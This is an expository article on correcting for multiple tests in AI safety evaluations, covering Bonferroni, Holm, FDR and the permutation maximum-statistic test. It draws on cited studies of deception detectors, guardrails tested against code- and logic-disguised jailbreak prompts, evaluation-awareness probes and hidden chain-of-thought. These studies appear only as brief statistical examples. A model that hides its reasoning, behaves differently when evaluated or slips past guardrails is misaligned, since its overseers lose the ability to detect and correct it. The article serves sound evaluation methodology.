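# Multiple-testing correction with the maximum statistic, and what threshold-crossing claims mean, in safety evaluations with many models, cohorts and diagnostics

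## Why many tests in one safety evaluation produce false alarms

Multiple testing means running many hypothesis tests on one body of data and then picking out the positive results. Each test carries a small chance of a false alarm, and those chances accumulate over many tests. Statisticians have worked on corrections since the 1950s, and fields that test thousands of hypotheses at once, such as genetics, now use them routinely. Safety evaluations of AI systems have the same structure because evaluators usually run several models on several kinds of material, score the outputs in several ways, and look through the results for anything alarming.

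The running example is an invented evaluation in which a team tests 4 models on 5 cohorts with 6 diagnostics. A cohort is a group of items, users or model checkpoints that the team analyses together. Here, each cohort is a set of prompts about a different hazard. A diagnostic is a measurement on a model, such as its refusal rate or the score of a detector meant to distinguish deceptive answers from honest ones. Model, cohort and diagnostic are the three axes of the evaluation, and a cell is one combination of the three. There are 4 × 5 × 6 = 120 cells, each with its own score and its own possible test.

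Each cell's test has a null hypothesis, the claim that may be rejected. For a deception detector, the null is usually "this diagnostic carries no signal", which means an AUROC of 0.5. AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a random deceptive answer above a random honest one. Testing whether the AUROC exceeds a cutoff that matters for a decision, such as 0.70, requires a different null. The p-value is the probability, computed as if the null were true, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. Under a true null, the p-value is at or below any level c with probability at most c (Hemerik, 2026, *Multiple Testing*). When the null is true, an analyst who rejects whenever p ≤ 0.05 will therefore reject it, producing a false positive, at most 5% of the time. Failing to reject supports no conclusion, so a cell without a rejection is not evidence that a model is safe.

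### The arithmetic for 120 cells

Suppose all 120 null hypotheses in the table are true, the tests are independent, and each has exactly a 5% chance of a false positive. The team should then expect 120 × 0.05 = 6 false positives. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^120, or about 99.8%, and about 8% of such evaluations would produce ten or more.

Smaller tables have the same problem in a milder form. The last two columns give the corrected levels derived further on.

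| Independent tests | Expected false positives at 5% | Chance of at least one | Bonferroni level | Šidák level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 5% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 6 (one model, one cohort) | 0.3 | 26% | 0.00833 | 0.00851 |
| 30 (one model) | 1.5 | 79% | 0.00167 | 0.00171 |
| 120 (the whole table) | 6 | 99.8% | 0.000417 | 0.000427 |

### Error rates for a whole family of tests

To control false alarms, the team needs an error rate that applies to the whole table rather than to each cell. The classical choice is the family-wise error rate (FWER), the probability of at least one false positive in a family, which is the set of tests whose error rate the team controls together. Here the family is all 120 cells, though the team could choose to group the tests differently.

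Lehmann and Romano (2005), in *Generalizations of the Familywise Error Rate*, require a procedure to hold the FWER at or below the chosen level α for every possible combination of true and false hypotheses. Statisticians call this strong control. Weak control guarantees that limit only when every null is true, and a two-stage procedure shows why this is not enough. Suppose a team first runs one global test, at 5%, of the null hypothesis that there is no effect in any of the 120 cells. If that test rejects, the team tests each cell at 5% without correction. When all nulls are true, the global test stops the analysis 95% of the time, so the FWER is at most 5%. But if one detector works extremely well in a single cell, the global test rejects almost every time, and the uncorrected tests yield about six false positives among the 119 empty cells. Most evaluators expect to find some real effects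 among many empty cells, and in that situation the procedure offers no protection.

Strong control of the FWER at 5% means that every rejection is correct in at least 95% of evaluations. Hemerik points out that the rejections in a given report do not therefore have a 95% probability of being correct, because if all the nulls are true, any rejection is certainly wrong.

The false discovery rate (FDR) is more lenient than the family-wise error rate (FWER). It is the expected share of rejections that are false, with the share set to zero when there are no rejections. Suppose the team rejects 40 of its 120 nulls and 2 of those rejections are wrong. The false share is 5%, which a procedure with an FDR of 5% allows on average. Under the FWER, the evaluation counts as a failure, just as it would if all 40 rejections were wrong. When every null is true, the two rates are equal because any rejection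 makes the false share 100%. As *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations* makes explicit, the FDR is an average over hypothetical repetitions of the evaluation. The false share in one dataset can differ from that average.

Lehmann and Romano motivate the lenient error rates with problems of tens or hundreds of thousands of tests, where FWER control is unlikely to detect individual effects. The choice of error rate can still change a conclusion when there are far fewer tests, as in a table of 120 cells. *ProactBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models go beyond what a user literally asked for, tests 36 correlations between pairs of benchmark measures across 16 models. One of its new measures correlated significantly with 3 of 6 existing benchmarks before correction. All 3 correlations remained significant under FDR control, but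 none did after correction for the FWER.

### Bonferroni and Šidák

The simplest correction divides the permitted error equally among the tests. With m tests, Bonferroni's method rejects a null only if its p-value is at most α/m, which here is 0.05/120 = 0.000417. By Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one of several events occurs is no larger than the sum of their probabilities. If N of the m nulls are true, each is falsely rejected with probability at most α/m, so the FWER is at most N × α/m, which cannot exceed α. This bound holds for any set of true nulls and any dependence among the tests, so Bonferroni's method has strong control provided the individual p-values are valid.

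Šidák's method assumes the tests are independent, which allows a slightly higher per-test level than Bonferroni's. If each of m tests runs at level c, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − (1 − c)^m. Setting this equal to α gives c = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/m), or 0.000427 for 120 tests. That is about 2.6% above Bonferroni's level, but an evaluator can rarely check the independence assumption. The method remains safe but becomes conservative when p-values are positively dependent. It can be too liberal when they are negatively dependent, as *Bayesian Nonparametric Sensitivity Analysis of Multiple Test Procedures Under Dependence* (2024) sets out. One-sided tests of "model A beats model B" and "model B beats model C" can be negatively dependent, since a lucky run for B makes the first rejection less likely and the second more likely.

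Both methods reduce power, the chance of detecting an effect that exists, so a safety evaluation that uses them may miss a real hazard. In a two-sided test on a normally distributed statistic, an estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from the null value to be significant at the 5% level, and at least 3.53 at the Bonferroni level of 0.000417. If a sample is large enough to give a single test at the 5% level an 80% chance of detecting some effect, the chance falls to about 23% at the Bonferroni level.

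### Why the cells are not independent

The 120 cells are not independent, because they share data. All four models answer the same prompts, so an unusually easy or ambiguous batch shifts all their scores together. The models may also be checkpoints of one training run or fine-tuned versions of one base model, in which case they tend to fail on the same items. The six diagnostics often measure overlapping properties of the same outputs.

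Comparing 4 models pairwise takes 6 tests. If these tests were independent and each used a 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive would be 26%. In the simulation in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), it was about 19%. There is also indirect evidence that diagnostics overlap. In *ProactBench*, 13 of the 15 correlations among existing benchmarks stayed significant after FWER correction, which requires large correlations when there are only 16 models. Benchmarks that rank models similarly don't necessarily share sampling noise, but diagnostics computed from the same outputs usually do.

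Bonferroni's method does not account for dependence between tests. If the six diagnostics were copies of one another, the table would hold only 20 distinct tests, and a level of 0.05/20 = 0.0025 would suffice, six times the level that Bonferroni sets for 120. At Bonferroni's level, the true FWER in this case is at most 0.8%, so the team loses power by controlling false alarms more strictly than it intended. Real diagnostics fall somewhere between identical and independent. Hemerik explains that the smallest p-value among the true nulls tends to be larger under strong positive dependence than under independence, so a level well above α/m would still be valid, but analysts often do not know the dependence structure. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) therefore lists Bonferroni on comparisons that share items as a common practice that needs replacing.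 The maximum-statistic procedure instead estimates the dependence from the data.

When the tests are dependent, the expected number of false positives without correction is still 6, but they occur in clusters. If the six diagnostics were identical, the chance of any false alarm would fall from 99.8% to 64%, but each false alarm would appear six times, for the same model and cohort. Someone reading the table would probably take six agreeing diagnostics for strong corroboration, even though all six reflect the same chance result.

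### What published evaluations do about it

Many benchmark papers report no statistical tests, so they have nothing to correct for multiple testing. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) started from 46,114 articles at six machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024, and narrowed them to 445 papers that introduced a language-model benchmark. After 29 experts coded these papers, 16.0% (about 71) were found to have "used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare the results". Arawjo cites this result as 16% of over 400 benchmark papers reporting any statistics, which is a broader category. *Measuring what Matters* also uses a looser phrase, "any statistical testing", in its recommendations. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, keeps the exact wording of the finding.

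The figure is somewhat uncertain because the review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and most papers had a single primary reviewer. On the 46 papers that two reviewers coded, chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.52 across all questions, which is moderate. The share of the reviewed papers that corrected for multiple testing is very unlikely to exceed 16%, since a correction applies only to tests or intervals.

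*A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) compares three models pairwise on ten safety prompts, which makes 30 tests, and states that they are uncorrected. Most of the reported differences between its third model and the other two have p-values around 10^-50 and would remain significant after any correction. But a comparison of 4.1% with 9.3% on a payroll prompt (p = 0.016) counts as significant in the table and would not meet the Bonferroni threshold for 30 tests, 0.0017.

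*Mind the GAP* (2026), on the safety of models that call software tools, applies a Bonferroni correction to 18 planned comparisons, and 16 remain significant. It also reports that its tests pool scenarios and repeated runs in a way that understates the standard errors. When the analysis used one random run per configuration, 13 of the 16 were still significant. Bonferroni's guarantee requires valid p-values, so the correction does not fix p-values that are too small because the standard errors were understated.

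*0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed accounting in its study of guardrails, the filters that developers place in front of a model to block harmful requests. The study separates refusals due to the guardrail from those due to the model's own training. Its central grid tests three defences on two open-weight models against two attacks, with 100 prompts per cell. One attack disguises a harmful request as code, and the other disguises it as formal logic. The first defence is a gate that blocks a prompt or passes it on. The second, ECSO, re-checks the model's answer and may regenerate it from a caption of the attached image. The third, SemanticSmooth, paraphrases the prompt and takes a majority vote. The study scores each defence under two protocols. In the "deployable" protocol, the defence receives the disguised prompt that the attacker sent. In the "granted"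 protocol, it receives the plain request behind the disguise, which no defence in use would have. Both protocols use the same prompts, so the study compares them with an exact McNemar test, which uses only the prompts whose outcome differs between the two.

Zhang and colleagues fixed four families of tests in advance and applied Holm's method within each at the 5% level. Holm's method is a stepwise refinement of Bonferroni. For m tests at level α, it compares the smallest p-value with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

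| Question of the family | Contrasts | Survive Holm |
|---|---|---|
| Does a defence score better when it reads the plain request? | 12 | 7 |
| Does a defence beat no defence, under either protocol? | 24 | 12 |
| Which stage of ECSO carries the effect? | 12 | 2 |
| Do guards block harmless traffic differently in text and in images? | 6 | 3 |
| All | 54 | 24 |

The paper treats the four families of tests separately, on the grounds that their questions do not compete and that pooling them would hide real effects. Testing each family at 5% allows up to a 20% chance of at least one false rejection in the paper.

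Zhang and colleagues judge that correction sharpens every headline result and removes none. That is fair for their main thesis, that the granted protocol inflates a defence's score, but correction weakens the evidence for installing the gate. Under the deployable protocol, the gate lowered the attacks' success rate by 9 to 20 points, and the reduction was significant in three of four cells before correction. After correction, only three deployable benefits remain significant across all the defences. Two of them must belong to SemanticSmooth, which cut the code attack's success rate by 55 and 58 points, so at most one of the gate's three results can still be significant. ECSO had no significant deployable benefit even before correction. The gate's differences still point the same way in all four cells, and the loss of significance does not show that it is useless, but the corrected results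 no longer justify claiming a benefit cell by cell.

Zhang and colleagues warn that the Holm correction they use covers chance variation across prompts but not variation between collections. Results vary between collections because models do not always answer identically and because companies change the systems behind their APIs. In eighteen cells collected on more than one day under the same configuration, attack success differed by 0 to 10 points, with a median of 2. Their remedy is to collect the data again, which they did for the central grid. Across twelve gaps between the granted and deployable scores, the median change was 3 points, but one ECSO gap that had survived Holm's correction the first time fell from 23 points to 10.

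## Which tests count as one family

Every correction for multiple testing depends on which tests the analyst counts together. Suppose one cell of the running example has a p-value of 0.002. Bonferroni's method rejects that cell's null hypothesis if the family is the 20 tests of one diagnostic, because the threshold is then 0.05/20 = 0.0025. It does not reject if the family is the 30 tests of one model (threshold 0.00167) or all 120 tests in the table (threshold 0.000417). The data are the same in all three cases, so the analyst needs to justify the choice of family without relying on the result.

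### Ways to divide the 120 cells

The table compares four choices. The detection column refers to an effect that a single test at the 5% level would find 80% of the time.

| Family | Number of families | Bonferroni level | Chance of detection | Limit on the chance of any false rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 120 cells | 1 | 0.000417 | 23% | 5% |
| The 30 cells of each model | 4 | 0.00167 | 37% | 20% |
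| The 20 cells of each diagnostic | 6 | 0.0025 | 41% | 30% |
| A registered list of 5 cells | 1 | 0.01 | 59% | 5% within the list, no limit outside it |

Treating all 120 tests as one family protects any claim the team picks out of the table, including "the worst result in this evaluation is real". Using one family per model protects a separate verdict on each model. That suits four developers who each decide about their own release, but it does not protect a headline about whichever model looked worst. With this choice, at least one of the four models gets a false alarm about 18% of the time if all the nulls are true and the tests are independent. Using one family per diagnostic protects claims such as "this detector works for at least one model and cohort". If the team registers a list of five hypotheses before collecting data, the correction protects only those five, and the other 115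 cells are exploratory.

The structure of the data allows more than one choice of family. *Adjusting for selection bias in testing multiple families of hypotheses* (2011) describes problems in which each hypothesis carries two "tags", so analysts can group the hypotheses by either one. The cells here carry three. The paper also treats picking out interesting families as a selection step that needs its own error control. A team could combine each model's 30 p-values into one test, correct across the four models, and then examine individual cells in the models that pass. The combined test sometimes shows that a model has an effect in at least one cell even when the signal is too weak to show which one.

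*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of models that misbehave broadly after narrow fine-tuning, defines a family as a set of tests "among which one could have chosen a winner". The study applies Holm's method across several interventions compared with the same baseline model, because it could have reported whichever worked best. It leaves one primary comparison uncorrected because that comparison was fixed before the run. Under this rule, a team that would raise an alarm over any of the 120 cells has a family of 120 tests.

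### Comparisons made but not reported

A comparison belongs to the family even if the analyst leaves it out of the report, because it could have been the main result. In *evalci*, a software library for comparing language-model evaluations, Chandrahas (2026) applies this principle to nine models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 14,042 questions. A ranking draws attention to the eight gaps between neighbours, but Chandrahas applied Holm's method to all 36 pairs of models. Five of the neighbouring gaps remained significant. The other three, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, each had an adjusted p-value of 0.065, which already includes the correction and is above the 0.05 threshold.

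The three values are identical because of how Holm's method adjusts p-values. It multiplies the smallest p-value by 36, the next by 35 and so on, then raises any adjusted value that is lower than the one before it to match. These three gaps have the largest p-values, so their multipliers are 3, 2 and 1. The smallest of the three, about 0.022 before correction, becomes 0.065, and the other two are raised to the same value. A normal approximation from the published accuracies puts all three uncorrected p-values between about 0.02 and 0.03, so each gap would have counted as significant without correction.

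In this example, correcting for only the eight highlighted pairs would also have given 0.065. The other 28 pairs differ by at least 2.5 points, so Holm's method rejects them first and the same three multipliers remain. Extra comparisons raise the corrected p-values more when they show no effect. If those 28 pairs had been null, a neighbouring gap with an uncorrected p-value of 0.005 could have had a corrected p-value of 0.155 instead of 0.015.

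Because only total scores were public, Chandrahas reconstructed each model's right and wrong answers and compared the models without matching by question. A matched test would probably be more sensitive because models tend to fail the same questions, so three is likely an upper limit on the number of unresolved gaps.

*Why multiple hypothesis test corrections provide poor control of false positives* (2021) points out that researchers have an incentive to leave out non-significant comparisons, because a smaller family means a milder correction. Correction also controls false positives only within each family, so an analyst who divides the tests into many small families can report that every p-value is corrected and still have a high chance of a false positive overall.

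### Layers, prompts and judges as hidden axes

Some comparisons never appear as cells because the analyst makes them while setting up a diagnostic. If a team tries several layers, prompts or judges and keeps the best, that choice adds another axis to the evaluation. If the deception detector in the running example can read any of 30 layers of a model, its 20 cells stand for 600 possible tests.

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, studied whether open models can tell evaluation prompts from ordinary use. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activations at one layer. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the best of 15 layers had an AUROC of 0.86 and the mean was 0.56. For Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, the best of 47 layers had 0.81 and the mean was 0.51. They interpret a large gap between the best and mean scores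 as a sign that the signal is in particular layers. That may be right, but the highest of many noisy scores exceeds their mean even if no layer has a signal. The 0.86 is the highest of all 1,107 layer scores in their results, which cover 36 model configurations.

Chance could raise the best layer's score more if there were fewer test questions, which Nayan and colleagues describe as a subset of 400. With all 400, split evenly between the two kinds, the best of 47 independent layers with no signal would score about 0.56 on average. With only 40, it would average about 0.70. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the score of 0.86, but the chosen layer would probably score lower on new data. Nayan and colleagues also tested ten Gemma models on a second dataset, and the best layer stayed the same in only two. In Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, it moved from layer 16 to layer 47.

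One remedy is to choose the layer on separate data. In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, which studies models of gene activity, Kendiukhov (2026) used brain-tissue data to choose layer 13 before examining the main dataset. In that dataset, scores from the model's attention weights did no better than simple correlations between genes (AUROC 0.704 against 0.703). A secondary search over all 18 layers, which chose the layer on one part of the data and scored it on another, found a small advantage at layer 15 that remained significant after Bonferroni correction (p = 0.017). The advantage reversed in an experiment that activated genes instead of suppressing them. Correcting for the search within one dataset cannot show that the chosen layer will do well in another. Another way to account for the search is a permutation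 test that repeats the layer selection inside each shuffle.

The choice of judge can matter even more. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests in their original wording and in four other framings, which makes 140 comparisons. After FDR correction, 1 comparison was significant when a keyword rule scored the answers, and 21 were significant when a language model scored them. The language model may simply recognise compliance better, and the paper reports both counts. But a team that tried both judges and published only the longer list would have run 280 tests while correcting for 140.

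### What family choice changed in published studies

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested how quickly a monitor detects a change in a safety classifier's inputs. The main experiment tested 4 classifiers under each of 5 kinds of change, and Leong applied Holm's method to 8 highlighted comparisons. Seven remained significant, with adjusted p-values below 0.01. The eighth was not significant even before correction. Its p-value of 0.077 was the largest, so Holm's method multiplied it by 1 and left it unchanged.

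The weak point is that Leong chose the family of eight after the results were available, as he discloses. The 20 combinations of classifier and change form 190 pairs, even before anyone groups the classifiers by type, and a correction for 8 tests does not account for a choice among 190. A p-value would have to be below 0.00026 to pass a Bonferroni correction for all 190. The seven results might pass, but adjusted values below 0.01 in a family of eight do not establish that they would.

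Singh, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, divided their tests by the claim each set supports. Their measure is meant to detect reasoning that a model does not write out. The primary family has 16 tests, from two models, two software setups and four datasets. Seven were significant before correction and six after it. A separate family of 24 tests checks whether the main result holds without one component of the measure, and all 24 remained significant. The researchers also recomputed the main result for all 63 possible subsets of components. Depending on the model and setup, 84% to 91% of the subsets were significant before correction and 65% to 84% after Holm's method.

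The primary result that lost significance was a negative control, a set of one-step arithmetic questions on which the measure should be near zero. Its p-value rose from 0.046 to 0.461. The correction thus removed evidence against the measure, and correcting across only the eight controls would also have removed it. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a non-significant control does not show that the true score is zero. Safety evaluators face this problem whenever they hope for a null result, because a larger family makes every cell more likely to come out non-significant.

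Kendiukhov's study has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Of its 153 tests, Kendiukhov labels 95 confirmatory and 58 descriptive. After FDR correction across the 95, 63 were significant, and Kendiukhov reports that the primary conclusions held under three other definitions of the family. That check is useful for the positive findings, many of which have extremely small p-values. But 5 of the 21 headline claims are that there is no difference, and they rest on nonsignificant results. Enlarging the family cannot overturn these claims, so their stability across definitions adds no support. One of the five, about T cells, is based on only seven gene perturbations.

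### Registration and gatekeeping

Registration limits a team's freedom to choose the family after seeing the data. Before collecting data, the team deposits a dated plan that names its hypotheses, tests, family and error level. Tests specified in the plan are confirmatory, and any others are exploratory. Exploratory results can still be important, but their p-values do not account for the search that produced them.

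Cochran (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, registered a reproduction of an earlier finding that a model's answer is more often correct if its uncertainty falls at every reasoning step. The plan separated primary from secondary hypotheses and named the family of tests to correct with Holm's method. An earlier draft corrected across 16 tests covering all the models, but the final version returned to the smaller registered family. Readers can tell from the plan that the smaller family came first. The four tests in that family with p-values all passed easily. Cochran also discloses that the original analysis code omitted the registered correction, and he excludes one unregistered experiment from every tally.

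Gatekeeping uses a registered order to avoid dividing the error level among all the tests. The team tests its primary family at 5% and, only if it rejects every primary null, tests the secondary family at the full 5% too, correcting within each family. This keeps the FWER at or below 5%. If some primary null is true, the team can reach the secondary family only by falsely rejecting that null, so any false rejection requires one in the primary family, which happens at most 5% of the time. If no primary null is true, false rejections can occur only in the secondary family, where the limit is also 5%.

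This differs from the two-stage procedure described earlier, in which a significant result on one global test allowed 120 uncorrected tests. *The sequential rejection principle of familywise error control* (2012) gives general conditions under which a procedure can base its next rejections on earlier ones and still keep strong control. Gatekeeping is one of its examples.

In the running example, the primary family might be the deception detector on the cyberattack cohort, with one test for each of the 4 models. Under Bonferroni's method, each test would use a threshold of 0.0125, far above 0.000417. The drawback is that if any primary test fails to reject, the plan allows no confirmatory claims from the secondary cells, even for a serious hazard with a p-value of 0.00001. The team should still report and investigate such a result.

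### Objections to correction

Some statisticians and epidemiologists reject routine correction. Kenneth Rothman (1990), in *No Adjustments Are Needed for Multiple Comparisons*, argued that correction assumes chance explains everything in the data. He considered this a poor premise for empirical science and argued that correction causes researchers to miss real effects. Thomas Perneger (1998), in *What's Wrong with Bonferroni Adjustments*, objected that the meaning of one result should not depend on how many other tests the researcher ran. He recommended that researchers describe which tests they ran and why.

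Mark Rubin makes a narrower argument in *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024). He accepts correction when the claim concerns a joint null hypothesis that a single rejection would overturn, such as "this model has no problem in any cell". He objects to using the family-wise error rate for a conclusion about one particular hypothesis. If the claim concerns a single cell, he argues, the relevant error rate is that of the cell's own test, which is 5%.

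Rubin's argument works for a cell the team named in advance, which is how the emergent-misalignment study treats its primary comparison. It fails for a cell the team chose because it had the smallest p-value. With 120 independent tests of true nulls, at least one p-value almost always falls below 0.05, so the error rate for the reported result is far above 5%. Similar reasoning answers Perneger's complaint, since the number of other tests matters when the analyst used their results to decide which one to report.

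Rothman's concern about missed effects carries more weight in safety work, where overlooking a hazard may do more harm than a false alarm. To miss fewer effects, a team can use uncorrected results to decide what to retest. Suppose 10 of the 120 cells have p-values below 0.05. The team collects new prompts for those 10 and tests each at 0.05/10 = 0.005, which keeps the FWER of the second round at or below 5%. If the new samples are as large as the original ones, an effect that a single 5% test would detect 80% of the time passes both rounds about 40% of the time, compared with 23% under a Bonferroni correction of the original table.

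## How the maximum-statistic test works

The maximum-statistic test, or max-T, estimates from the data how strict the correction for 120 overlapping cells needs to be. Suppose every null hypothesis in the family is true and a team rejects each cell whose test statistic exceeds some critical value. The team makes at least one false rejection exactly when the largest statistic in the table exceeds that value. To control the FWER, the team therefore only needs to know how large the largest statistic tends to be by chance.

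If a team uses the chance results of one typical cell as the reference distribution for a striking cell, it ignores the possibility that some other cell would have produced an even larger statistic. Brainder's *Why the maximum statistic?* (2017) explains this problem in a tutorial for brain imaging, where one scan involves thousands of tests.

### The single-step algorithm

Suppose all six diagnostics in the running example are deception detectors, and each cohort contains some prompts that tell a model to answer honestly and some that tell it to deceive. The null hypothesis in each cell is that the detector's scores are unrelated to whether a prompt is labeled honest or deceptive. The team then takes five steps.

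1. For each cell j, compute a standardised statistic, T_j = (AUROC − 0.5) / standard error.
2. Shuffle the labels among the prompts of each cohort, and use the same shuffled labels for all four models and all six detectors.
3. Recompute all 120 statistics with the shuffled labels, and record only the largest absolute value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are B recorded maxima.
5. Give each cell the adjusted p-value (1 + number of maxima at least as large as |T_j|) / (B + 1), and reject its null if this is at most α.

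If only AUROCs above 0.5 matter, the team can use a one-sided version, which omits the absolute values. The algorithm is "single-step" because it compares every cell with the same B maxima. A step-down version recomputes the maxima without the cells it has already rejected.

Shuffling labels requires no new answers from the models, so 10,000 shuffles of a table this size usually take little compute. They take more if each shuffle must also repeat other steps, such as the choice of layer described earlier. For example, *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, a method for analysing nerve fibres in brain scans, adjusts its statistics using information about how the fibres connect, and repeats the adjustment for every shuffle.

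The shared shuffle in step 2 preserves the dependence between cells. If two detectors give nearly the same scores, they also give nearly the same AUROC under any shuffled labels, so both together add little more to the maximum than one alone. Shuffling separately for each cell would remove this dependence. Novelli, Wollstadt and colleagues (2019), in *Large-scale directed network inference with multivariate transfer entropy and hierarchical statistical testing*, shuffle separately for each candidate variable and treat the results as independent. They show that, under this assumption, the maximum-statistic test is equivalent to Šidák's correction. The test can still control false positives, but it no longer benefits from overlap between the candidates.

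### Why the error rate holds when every null is true

The proof's only assumption is exchangeability, which means that if every null is true, relabelling the data doesn't change its joint distribution. How the team collected the data determines which parts it may shuffle.

Let M₀ be the largest absolute statistic in the real data and M₁, …, M_B the maxima from the shuffles. Under exchangeability, the real labels are just one more random arrangement, so M₀ is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all B + 1 maxima. The cell with the largest statistic has the smallest adjusted p-value in the table, which is

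(1 + number of shuffled maxima at least as large as M₀) / (B + 1).

The adjusted p-value of the largest statistic, M₀, is at most α only if M₀ ranks among the top α(B + 1) values. When every null is true, this has probability at most α. If the team rejects any cell, it also rejects the one with the largest statistic, so the probability of at least one rejection, which is the FWER in this case, is at most α.

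With B = 999 and α = 0.05, the team rejects any null hypothesis only if M₀ is among the 50 largest of 1,000 values. Ties raise the adjusted p-value, so they can only make the test stricter. The proof does not require independent cells or normally distributed statistics.

Novelli and colleagues tested their own procedure, which combines the maximum test with several others, on simulated networks with no links, so every link it found was a false positive. The rate of these errors was close to the chosen level for networks of 10 to 100 nodes.

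The 1 in the formula counts the real data as one of the arrangements, so the p-value is never zero. *Permutation in genetic association studies with covariates* (2016) includes the 1, while *Population-aware permutation-based significance thresholds for genome-wide association studies* uses the plain share of shuffled maxima that reach the statistic, which can be zero. Using the plain share raises the error rate more when there are fewer shuffles. With 20 shuffles, a plain share of at most 5% means that at most one shuffled maximum reaches the real one, which happens by chance in 2 of 21 cases, or 9.5%. With 1,000 shuffles, the error rate is 5.1%.

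The proof establishes only weak control, which means that the test limits the chance of any false positive when no cell contains a real effect. If some cells do contain real effects, controlling false positives in the remaining cells requires a further condition on the joint distribution of the statistics.

### An example with four cells

The following numbers are invented. A team tests a family of four cells, A to D, with 999 shuffles. The uncorrected p-values come from the normal distribution.

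| Cell | Statistic | Uncorrected p-value | Shuffled maxima at least as large | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.4 | 0.0007 | 3 | (1 + 3)/1,000 = 0.004 |
| B | 2.5 | 0.012 | 59 | (1 + 59)/1,000 = 0.060 |
| C | 2.2 | 0.028 | 129 | (1 + 129)/1,000 = 0.13 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.37 | 839 | (1 + 839)/1,000 = 0.84 |

Without correction, A, B and C would all be significant at the 5% level, but only A remains significant after correction. In 129 of the 999 shuffles, at least one of the four cells reached 2.2, so a value of 2.2 somewhere in this family is not unusual by chance.

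The team can make the same decisions with a critical value. At the 5% level, it rejects a cell if at most 49 shuffled maxima reach the cell's statistic, so the critical value is the 50th largest maximum, which the statistic must exceed. That value lies between 2.5, which 59 maxima reached, and 3.4, which 3 reached. *Multiple tests of association with biological annotation metadata* (2008) defines the critical value as the smallest number that the maximum stays at or below with probability at least 1 − α.

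Cell B's adjusted p-value of 0.060, estimated from 999 shuffles, has a standard error of about 0.0075, so a different set of random shuffles could have put it below 0.05. Bonferroni's method, applied to the normal p-value, would give B an adjusted p-value of 0.0497, which is significant at the 0.05 level. The shuffled maxima reached 2.5 more often than the normal distribution predicts, perhaps because the statistics come from small samples, or perhaps because of random variation among the shuffles. With 9,999 shuffles, the standard error would fall to about 0.0024. The team should fix the number of shuffles in advance, because adding more until B becomes significant would be another way of choosing a favourable result.

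Cell A's result also depends on the size of the family. Among 120 independent cells with normally distributed statistics, a value of 3.4 would have an adjusted p-value of about 0.08.

### How dependence changes the critical value

Brainder shows that if the cells are independent, the probability that the largest statistic stays within a critical value is the product of each cell's probability of staying within it. Šidák's method uses the same calculation, so the per-test level for 120 cells is again 0.000427. For two-sided tests on normally distributed statistics, the critical value is about 3.52.

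At the other extreme, if all 120 statistics are identical, the maximum is the absolute value of any one of them and the critical value is 1.96. The table shows some cases in between, again for two-sided normal tests. Its last column refers to an effect that a single test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time.

| Dependence among the 120 cells | Critical value | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
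| All cells independent | 3.52 | 24% |
| Correlation of 0.5 between every two cells | 3.34 | 30% |
| Six identical diagnostics, models and cohorts independent | 3.02 | 41% |
| Correlation of 0.9 between every two cells | 2.69 | 54% |
| All cells identical | 1.96 | 80% |

Moderate correlation between cells improves detection only slightly. If every pair of cells had a correlation of 0.5, the chance of detection would rise from 24% to 30%. In the running example, different cohorts contain different prompts, so cells from different cohorts should be close to independent. With five independent cohorts, the critical value cannot fall below 2.57, the value for five independent tests, however similar the models and diagnostics are.

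Dependence cannot raise the critical value above 3.52 here, because Zbyněk Šidák proved in 1967 that, for two-sided tests with jointly normal statistics, the critical value is highest when the statistics are independent. The danger from negative dependence described earlier applies to one-sided tests. Shuffling can still produce a critical value above 3.52 if the cells are small, because small samples produce extreme statistics more often than a normal distribution does.

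*Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall-Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann, 2011) describes strongly dependent tests as carrying the information of fewer "effective" tests. In the table's third row, the effective tests are the 20 independent blocks of six identical cells. The team does not need to know the blocks to use the maximum test, because the shuffles already reflect them.

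Meinshausen and colleagues also compare the method with the best single threshold an analyst could choose if they already knew the dependence and which nulls are true, an ideal nobody can use in practice. They prove that the threshold from shuffling approaches this ideal as the number of tests grows without limit. The theorem requires few real effects relative to the number of blocks, and blocks that are small relative to the square root of the number of blocks. A table of 120 cells in 20 blocks of six is far from those conditions, since six is larger than the square root of 20, which is about 4.5. For such a table, the theorem is encouraging but does not guarantee that the threshold is close to the best one.

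### Cells that differ in size or scale

The algorithm uses one critical value for every cell, so the statistics must be on a common scale. Suppose each score is the accuracy of a yes-or-no classifier, where chance is 50%, and the team records the largest raw difference from 50% instead of the largest standardised statistic. Sixty cells contain 50 items each, and another sixty contain 1,000 each. At chance, the standard error of accuracy is 7.1 percentage points in the small cells and 1.6 points in the large ones.

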